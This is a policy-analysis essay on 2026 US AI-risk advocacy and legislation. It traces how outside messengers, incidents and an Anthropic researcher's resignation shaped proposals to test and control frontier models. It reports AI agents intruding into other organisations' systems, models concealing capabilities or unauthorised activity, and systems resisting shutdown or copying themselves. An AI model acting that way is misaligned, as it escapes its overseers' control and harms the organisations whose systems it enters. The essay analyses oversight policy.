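Outsiders sometimes asked for more than the safety groups did. The earliest text, the Center for AI Safety's sentence, asked only that reducing the risk of extinction be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". Someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence" and that the answer would require global action, but he did not say what action or by whom. The company heads who signed would probably have been much harder to win over if the sentence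 had proposed a remedy. Three members of Congress wrote the SAFE draft, which addresses the danger most directly among the bills that would still let AI development continue.

Dilution takes three forms. Messengers can drop the claim that AI might escape human control. They can keep it as one item in a list of harms, where a legislator can easily pass over it. Or they can keep it and ask for a remedy too weak to deal with it. The same text can do more than one of these.

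### The claim left out

The signatories of the Humans First letter warned that frontier AI could endanger cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and national defence "if deployed recklessly or without proper safeguards", according to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*. WCBM also lists children, workers and the American "way of life". The Decoder reports a complaint that some companies had talked of selling their best systems to countries with different values. People misusing AI, or companies being careless with it, could cause all of these harms. Reports from four outlets quote or summarise the letter, and none mentions a system that resists correction.

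The letter's signatories wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before companies deployed dangerous models, as quoted in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). They compared this with the rules on nuclear materials and the certification of aircraft. Schiff, who led the prosecution at Trump's first impeachment trial, would put much the same demand into law with his MONITOR Act, which would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which defines loss of control, has no such requirement.

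The missing claim can matter even though the president's allies asked for the right policy, because the reason for a test affects what the testers look for. To find out whether a model can help design a bioweapon, examiners ask it to try and measure how far it gets. To find out whether a model might escape human control, they have to learn how it behaves when nothing suggests it is being watched, and whether it hides some of its abilities from them. If Congress or the president told an agency to worry about bioweapons and hacking, it could do that job well without ever running the second kind of test.

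The group's later demands moved further from the subject. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" platform with export controls and visa restrictions, as Gold (2026) reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Those measures affect who gets American technology and who comes to work on it, but neither would make a model built in California easier to shut down.

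### One danger in a list

The first seven principles of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* are about keeping people in charge. They repeat the demand to prohibit superintelligence, and call for off-switches and a ban on designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. The Future of Life Institute and its partners also wanted "pre-development review" of highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control. Of the bills in the table, only the outright ban would apply that early.

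The other 26 principles cover monopolies, childhood, privacy, legal liability and much else, and signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the whole, so the Declaration is easy to use selectively. The phrase "pre-deployment testing" appears only in a principle about chatbots, which asks for checks on whether they make users more suicidal. A senator could therefore support a law on testing chatbots, cite the Declaration accurately and do nothing about systems that resist shutdown. The preamble, which only the Future of Life Institute signed, does not conflict with that use. It is about a "race to replace" people as workers, companions and decision-makers, and does not mention extinction.

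Hawley and Blumenthal put loss of control first among the incidents their testing programme would study. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) also covers weapons in the hands of adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets, and "scheming behavior". But its opening statement of what Congress believes lists only risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and markets, so a member who read only that far would think the bill was about security and jobs.

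The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is also too broad. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, including a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", which is what safety groups fear. But it also covers a system that "deviates from rules" its operators have set or acts contrary to an instruction, so a large model that issued a refund against company policy would qualify. The programme is supposed to collect data on how likely such incidents are. The Energy Department could therefore report that loss of control was common when most of the incidents were small mistakes, and Congress could learn to ignore the term. The separate definition of scheming is much better targeted. It covers systems that deceive the people running them, for example by hiding their capabilities or goals.

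### Remedies that start too late or stop too soon

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, anyone who develops a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part in the testing programme and hand over code, training data or the model on request. Nobody could release such a model without taking part, and the penalty for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day. After the tests, the department would give the developer a report on the risks, but the developer could still release the model however badly it had done.

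The sponsors designed the programme to find out what the permanent rules should be. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a framework for federal oversight, including options for licences and for automatic monitoring of computing hardware. Officials would also have to draw up ways of managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, up to and including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Because the danger might arrive within a few years, it matters a great deal whether the recommendations become law.

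When a rule takes effect matters as much as how strict it is. Hawley and Blumenthal define deployment as giving someone access to a model outside the developer's custody, so their ban would not apply while a company used the model internally. The MONITOR Act and the Humans First letter also put the decisive check before release. The July break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test environment, so a rule requiring approval before release would have applied only after the damage.

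The SAFE draft would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Even these rules might not have covered the July models if running a model in a test environment does not count as using it, but evaluators on site would have had a better chance of noticing what the models did there.

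Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow the office to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with nobody checking each step. A limit on the pace of improvement would give people time to examine each new model before it helped build the next, which a one-time test of a single model would not. The drawback is that, although the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

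The bills also differ on who tests the models. Under the SAFE draft the government does, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argued in an endorsement collected by Capitol Releases that it was useless to write perfect rules and then leave them fixed, because the technology moves faster than any law. He wanted a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for the results. His point about speed is fair, but if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers will have a reason to be lenient, as the agencies that rated mortgage bonds did before 2008. The regulator would have to punish bad verifiers as well as bad developers.

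The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar avoids most of these weaknesses, since a company that is barred from building superintelligence cannot lose control of it. But it is hard to decide which systems the ban should cover. It would also apply to systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that this would criminalize today's AI. If that reading is right, the bill would shut down products that a hundred million Americans use, and few of its potential supporters would accept that.

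The AI Kill Switch Act, which is outside the ten, proposes a narrower remedy. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or turn them off, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This requirement directly addresses loss of control, and it would be cheap. It would work against a system that misbehaves without resisting. If a system could disable the switch, or copy itself to a computer the switch did not reach, the requirement would only be as good as the company's proof that its switch still worked.

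### The argument over broad coalitions

In *The Flood*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Anton Leicht made the strongest case that broad alliances have done the safety argument some harm. His example was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and given the Commerce Department's testing office more money. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development for three years, a step known as preemption.

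Leading safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht wrote that the advertisements were "silent on the safety merits". Leicht thought the safety groups had tied themselves to an "almost impossibly broad" alliance during the earlier fight against a ban on state AI laws. The child-safety groups, unions and populists in that alliance would never trade state laws for rules on the most powerful models, so the safety groups could not either.

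The response of Brendan Steinhauser, who had signed the Humans First letter, fits this description. According to ArcaMax, he praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it, partly because he thought state laws "do far more for Americans on issues like child safety". That is reasonable for someone with several concerns, but someone who believed that loss of control was the greatest danger, and that the draft would reduce it, would need a very good reason to put child safety first.

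Concern about catastrophe was itself a reason to oppose preemption, independent of the alliance. The legal researcher Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would sweep away so many state laws. Someone concerned only with catastrophe could oppose preemption if a state might pass something stronger in the next three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". These objections explain why the groups opposed the draft, but not why the advertisements left out frontier safety.

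The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft covered content moderation and the disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI, as well as frontier models. On 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the part about frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post by an admirer of the larger draft, welcomed the speed. According to its summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill provides for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Separating the frontier rules from everything else is close to what Leicht wanted, and Trahan and Obernolte did it without the safety groups changing their allies.

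According to Leicht, the safety groups were also betting that they would get a better deal later if they defeated this one. Judging by the text of the bills, they looked right by December. None of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", and all three would let the government block a dangerous model. The summer's incidents probably did more to bring this about than the advertisements did. But the stronger terms came with less Republican support. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, and Maloy was the only Republican backing any of the three.

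Leicht took seriously the counterargument that a group refusing to join the alliance would be principled but useless, because Democrats will drive any regulation of technology and no Democrat can win against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. He answered that money and numbers bring diminishing returns in a fight that both sides have already funded. He preferred separate organisations that could each make the safety case to a different political camp, disagreeing about jobs and preemption while agreeing about dangerous models. The weakness of this plan is that a senator who hears several versions of the case may choose the mildest.

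He was right that the safety groups had "no stable ask". The Future of Life Institute drafted a call to prohibit superintelligence and repeated it in the Declaration, but in September it signed a letter to the Senate that asked for binding standards instead. One of its staff had signed the Humans First letter, which demanded approval before release. These requests are compatible, and the September signatories called theirs "the minimum threshold". But a legislator could back only the weakest of the four documents and truthfully say that the institute had supported it.

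That same September letter is the best evidence that a broad coalition can stay focused on the gravest risks. Its 20 signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the children's media group Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and fewer than half focused mainly on advanced AI. Yet the text, published by Carson's group (ARI 2026), describes the danger more plainly than the other four letters. The signatories told senators that AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", complained that companies had not been open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models", and wanted independent examination of models before companies used them internally. Chatbots and children appear in one clause near the end, among other measures that the signatories said deserved attention.

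Several things could explain the difference from the Humans First letter of four months earlier. Between the two letters, the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation gave groups with no interest in superintelligence something concrete to worry about. Policy organisations in Washington also drafted the September letter for senators, whereas Humans First was writing to Trump on behalf of pastors and activists. Two letters are too few to separate these causes, but the comparison shows that consumer and family groups will sign a statement about losing control of AI when asked.

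Defenders of the broad approach also argue that the same rules serve both purposes. An independent audit can reveal that a chatbot encourages self-harm or that a model deceives its makers, and a duty to report incidents is useful in either case. They can cite support for safeguards among people who are not worried about catastrophe, such as the conservatives in the July focus groups who backed every policy in the script. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters favoured human oversight of AI systems. The institute wrote the questions, and respondents had to choose between opposing statements, a format that tends to produce large majorities when one statement is much easier to like. Even half that support would be useful, because it would last if voters came to share LeCun's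 doubts about catastrophe.

Protecting children and controlling dangerous AI models can share laws and regulators only up to a point. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 owed much to public anger about harm to children, but it also gave the regulator Ofcom duties covering fraud and terrorism, so a campaign about children did lead to a broader law. Ofcom's role under the Act, however, is to regulate what people come across online. A model could copy itself out of a company's test system without showing anyone harmful content, and a content regulator would have no reason to inspect that company.

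Much therefore depends on whether a first, weaker law leads to a stronger one or takes its place. Suppose a law with limits like those in the SAFE draft would halve the risk of losing control of AI but has a 5% chance of passing, while a milder law that parents and unions also want would cut the risk by a tenth and has a 30% chance. On average, the strong law would reduce the risk by 2.5% and the milder one by 3%, a difference too small to decide between them. The broad coalition would clearly be worth it if the milder law gave officials the staff and evidence to ask for more, but not if members of Congress decided they had already dealt with AI.

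Hawley's own bills give a little evidence, and it is discouraging. His bill on chatbots and children had received a unanimous committee vote by April 2026. The evaluation bill, which he and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, was still waiting for a committee vote in autumn 2026. Some of the delay may be because it went to a different committee, Commerce. But the senators had the same grievance against the same companies in both cases, and only the bill about the danger to children got a vote.

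## What changed in Washington, and when

Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill went a year without a committee vote, but Washington was taking AI more seriously by the end of that year. Dozens of members of Congress had called for action, and President Trump, who had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, had set up a task force. If the new messengers caused these changes, their letters and speeches should have come first. The same test applies to two rival explanations: a run of incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems, and warnings from people inside the AI companies.

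| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws | Government |
| 22 October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Outside messengers |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Government |
| 18 May 2026 | Humans First letter becomes public | Outside messengers |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of an order on testing AI models | Government |
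| 2 June | Trump signs a weaker version | Government |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in; reports of other incidents follow | Incidents |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees sign a letter on pacing AI development | Insiders |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Insiders |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown; Elon Musk and Sam Altman agree | Insiders |
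| 14 September | Trump calls the danger a hoax | Government |
| 4 October | Trump announces a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" | Government |
| 3 November | Democrats win the midterm elections | Voters |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails" | Government |
| Early December | Three proposals to regulate the most powerful models, none of them law | Government |

### Outsiders on their own

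The Senate vote came nearly four months before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its statement, and before Humans First existed. Populist Republicans helped defeat the moratorium, but they were defending state laws, songwriters and children. The tally also overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn fell apart. The vote is good evidence that a few determined Republicans can change their party's position, but no evidence that recruiting them to sign statements achieves anything.

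After the October statement, federal policy moved in the opposite direction. Within weeks the White House was defending its AI plans against conservatives. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quotes Michael Toscano, who later signed the Humans First letter, saying that Trump needed to hear from religious Americans, workers and the "pro-family and child-safety movement". In December Trump signed the order on overriding state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes as the background to his later order. From October to December, the outside messengers were largely alone in pressing the issue, without a famous incident or resignation to draw attention to it, and they made no visible change to federal policy. But three months is a short time, and few presidents reverse a policy because of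 an open letter.

### The order of May and June

The Humans First letter is a better test, because its signatories asked Trump for something he was about to decide. He was already considering the subject because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had limited its release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could voluntarily give the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn reported that in the week before the letter became public, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested a system like the one for approving drugs, which was close to the letter's main demand.

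The letter became public on a Monday. That Thursday, Trump called off the ceremony while technology executives were on their way to it. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all phoned him with objections. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. The signatories had just asked for compulsory testing and government approval, so their letter may have made his fear more believable, though there is no public evidence that he used the letter.

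Twelve days later Trump signed a revised order. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government would now get up to 30 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly disclaims any authority to require licences or clearance. The letter's central demand had therefore failed completely.

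*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) compares the order with the president's earlier policy, and by that standard it was a big change. But a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) justifies the order by citing what models can now do in cyberattacks, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them. Officials had acquired this concern about misuse from Mythos. The best evidence for the outsiders' influence is that the order came back after Trump had postponed it indefinitely. FLI published its poll of Republican voters the day after the postponement, and the president may have noticed that his own supporters wanted testing. But the officials who had negotiated the first version also still wanted an order, and their persistence could explain its return equally well.

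### Incidents, then a resignation

After 21 July, companies and reporters disclosed a series of incidents. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists intrusions into other organisations' systems by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, though Anthropic did not make its disclosure until October.

Some members of Congress reacted before any insider made headlines. Greg Casar and other House Democrats sent OpenAI questions within weeks. Three days after Coxon resigned, Ted Lieu was already promoting the AI Kill Switch Act, which he had written with Nathaniel Moran, so the two had probably drafted it with the break-in in mind. Moran is the most useful example because he is a Republican.

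Most of the people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of the break-in. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also made little impression outside the industry. Its signatories asked the government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Coxon resigned seven weeks after the break-in. He had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) carried the Associated Press's account of his complaints about unsafe practices. He accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic,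 replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Johnston wrote that polling by Blue Rose Research suggests the public's attention to AI rose more in a week after the resignation than in the whole of the previous year. That year included the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the encyclical, the Humans First letter and the break-in. Blue Rose measured salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others, so the finding does not mean that more people believed Coxon.

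Blue Rose advises Democrats. The technology think tank ITIF, in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), attacked an earlier Blue Rose survey as a messaging exercise to find phrases that "increase support for Democrats". That is a good reason to distrust Blue Rose's wording on policy, but it matters less when comparing the same measure over time. A more serious limit is that attention to AI started low. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (2026) that even after the jump, AI ranked 22nd among voters' issues, about level with crime.

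The incidents may have helped move the public by making Coxon easier to believe. Insiders had given similar warnings before. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and none of their departures had this effect. In a discussion that The Argument published after its poll in early June, one participant worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. The break-in was something like a crisis, but most people learned of the danger from Coxon after he resigned.

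If the incidents and the resignation were both necessary, neither has a fixed share of the credit. Suppose Congress had a 5% chance of passing serious rules with neither, 15% with only the incidents, 10% with only the resignation and 50% with both. Removing the resignation would lower the chance by 35 points, and removing the incidents would lower it by 40. Those losses add up to 75 points, although the two together raised the chance by only 45. One campaigner could therefore truthfully credit the resignation with most of the increase, and another could truthfully credit the incidents.

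Yet the employees' letter came a week after the break-in and was signed by more than 1,100 insiders, so an incident followed by an insider warning was not enough either. Coxon gave up his shares, which the signatories did not have to do, and put the claim in a sentence that anyone could repeat. Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then agreed with him in public.

The chief executives followed within days. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which suggests the discussion there began before Coxon resigned. Amodei published four days after the resignation but gave the Hugging Face break-in as his reason, writing that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and asked for antitrust protection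 so that competitors could agree to slow down.

### What lawmakers gave as reasons

Three days after the resignation, Solender (2026) reported members' reactions in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Dozens of members, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress the day after Coxon's post, so he almost certainly prompted her request. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, argued that regulation was straightforward because "everyone, including the industry" wanted it, and he saw the companies' own requests for rules as a reason to pass some.

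Others pointed to the incidents. 95.5 WSB's *Lawmakers demand answers as new warnings raise concerns over advanced AI* (2026) reported that Richard Blumenthal had written to Altman about OpenAI's agents and the "stunning failure" of its safeguards. He and Hawley later used the incidents to press for a vote on their bill. The News International credited Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto one piece of legislation, but Hawley and Blumenthal had already been sponsoring a bill together for a year.

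The fullest bipartisan statement of reasons is a letter of 17 November from the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They gave the new task force four reasons for urgency: serious flaws that AI had found in PHP, the software behind millions of websites; unauthorised AI agents in bank customers' accounts; cyberattacks in Japan; and a Chinese model that had tried to connect to a server in China. They mentioned no scientist, general, pastor or former employee. They wanted better cyber defence, along with security standards for the agents that provide it.

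That remedy suggests that incidents can dilute the loss-of-control argument as easily as a new messenger can. Cantwell and Rounds did warn of agents that exceed their instructions and conceal unauthorised activity, which is close to the original argument. But most of their letter is about attackers, and a country with excellent defences against hackers could still build an AI system that nobody could correct.

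These statements are weak evidence against the influence of outside messengers. Members talked about Coxon in September because reporters asked about Coxon. A senator is also more likely to cite a security flaw in an official letter than to admit that Steve Bannon made a vote easier. Aides might know better what moved their members, but no reporter or researcher appears to have published interviews asking them.

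### The president's tone

Trump's apparent change of mind was smaller than his most quoted remarks suggest. In the same week that he called the danger a hoax, he told reporters "we can put guardrails", while complaining about "negative forces" raising the subject, according to Hendrix. In November he said he did not mind guardrails, Reuters reported, which repeated his earlier position with less hostility. He added that they must not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

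The task force was more of a departure. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that at its first meeting it commissioned a study of AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". So within about a month of the hoax post, the government planned to examine loss of control. The job of setting up incident reporting went to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had attacked the push for AI safety on Fox News.

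The order of events in the 20 days between the hoax post and the task force can't prove what caused the change. In that time Hinton briefed senators, Bernie Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban, the pope said that fears about AI were not "fake news", and Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents. Trump was also due to host Xi Jinping. Any of these could have influenced him, or he could have been reacting to the polls. Evidence from inside the White House, such as a draft of the announcement written before the pope spoke, could show which of these mattered, but none is public.

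The elections are another explanation, and a strong one for what Congress did afterwards. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) called the Democrats' win a "paradigm-shifting moment" for AI policy, though they accepted that people had not voted on AI alone. Democrats lead all three December proposals, and they would have had more reason to write ambitious bills once they knew they would control Congress, no matter who had been warning them.

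### Cover for Republicans

Outside messengers could still have mattered without persuading anyone. A Republican member who already favours testing has to consider what a primary opponent would say about a vote for it. A letter from Bannon, Amy Kremer and three dozen church leaders could make the charge of siding with liberals harder to believe.

Johnston described the weeks after Coxon's resignation as a "preference cascade", in which people start to voice a view they have privately held because others have. Suppose ten Republican senators favour compulsory testing. One will say so after hearing one other voice, the next after hearing two, and so on up to ten. If nobody starts, all ten stay silent. If the Humans First letter counts as the first voice, the senator who needs one speaks, then the senator who needs two, until all ten have spoken without anyone changing their opinion. Without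 the senator who needs two, only one senator would speak. The same letter can therefore achieve a great deal or almost nothing, depending on small differences in who is willing to speak next.

The dates give this account little support so far. If the letter had given Republicans political cover, some should have come forward between May and the break-in in July. Jay Obernolte did co-write the June draft on frontier models, but Brendan Steinhauser, who had signed the letter, opposed it. Moran came forward after the incidents and Luna after the resignation. This looks more like a cascade that stopped early, since in December only one Republican, Celeste Maloy, was backing any of the three main proposals.

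Republicans in close races seem to have relied on public opinion for political cover instead. Hashim and colleagues quote Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, saying in the week of the hoax post that "we must slow down development of AI", and Susan Collins of Maine calling for a balance between promise and risk. In a poll they cite, 60% of voters wanted a slowdown even if China got ahead. Campaign money also became less of a threat. Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million to discourage regulation, but it reported no new donations for the last quarter before the elections. Hashim and Irwin judged that groups favouring safety rules had become a major source of funds.

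Kremer may have helped in ways that don't show up in legislation. In June, Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) summarised a Washington Post profile that treated her as one of the most prominent conservatives opposing Silicon Valley's influence over AI policy. But the rallies she was planning in five states were against data centres, so a Republican who attended one would have had political cover to oppose their construction rather than to act on AI risk.

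### The people with the label

Insiders drew the most attention in 2026, and many of them, including Hubinger, had ties to effective altruism or the groups around it. Coxon's post still went viral, and the rise in attention that Blue Rose measured happened while opponents were using the "effective altruist" label as hard as they could. This suggests that the label did not block warnings even from people with those ties. Two days after the resignation, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), which said the story had become "a lot more complicated".

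In 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at a government standards agency objected to the expected appointment of the safety researcher Paul Christiano because of his links to effective altruism. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a campaign advertisement two years later in Montana, a state Trump won easily, in which Christiano warns that AI might cause human extinction. The campaign did not treat him as a liability, and most of the voters it was addressing had probably never heard of effective altruism.

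The label may still have cost the insiders support among Republicans, the audience it was aimed at. Those who called for action in September were mostly Democrats, and Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency. But Trump's attacks, competition with China and loyalty to the president would have produced the same split without any mention of effective altruism. Hashim and colleagues also cite a September poll in which 60% of voters, and 65% of swing voters, thought that AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". In July, conservatives in the Engagious focus groups were not persuaded by the same kind of speaker. Either some people changed their minds over the summer, or those who still disbelieved the executives were mostly conservatives.

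The bluntest skeptic Solender found was the top Democrat on a committee, who would speak only anonymously. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. As Solender reported it, the objection was to the prediction itself and did not involve effective altruism.
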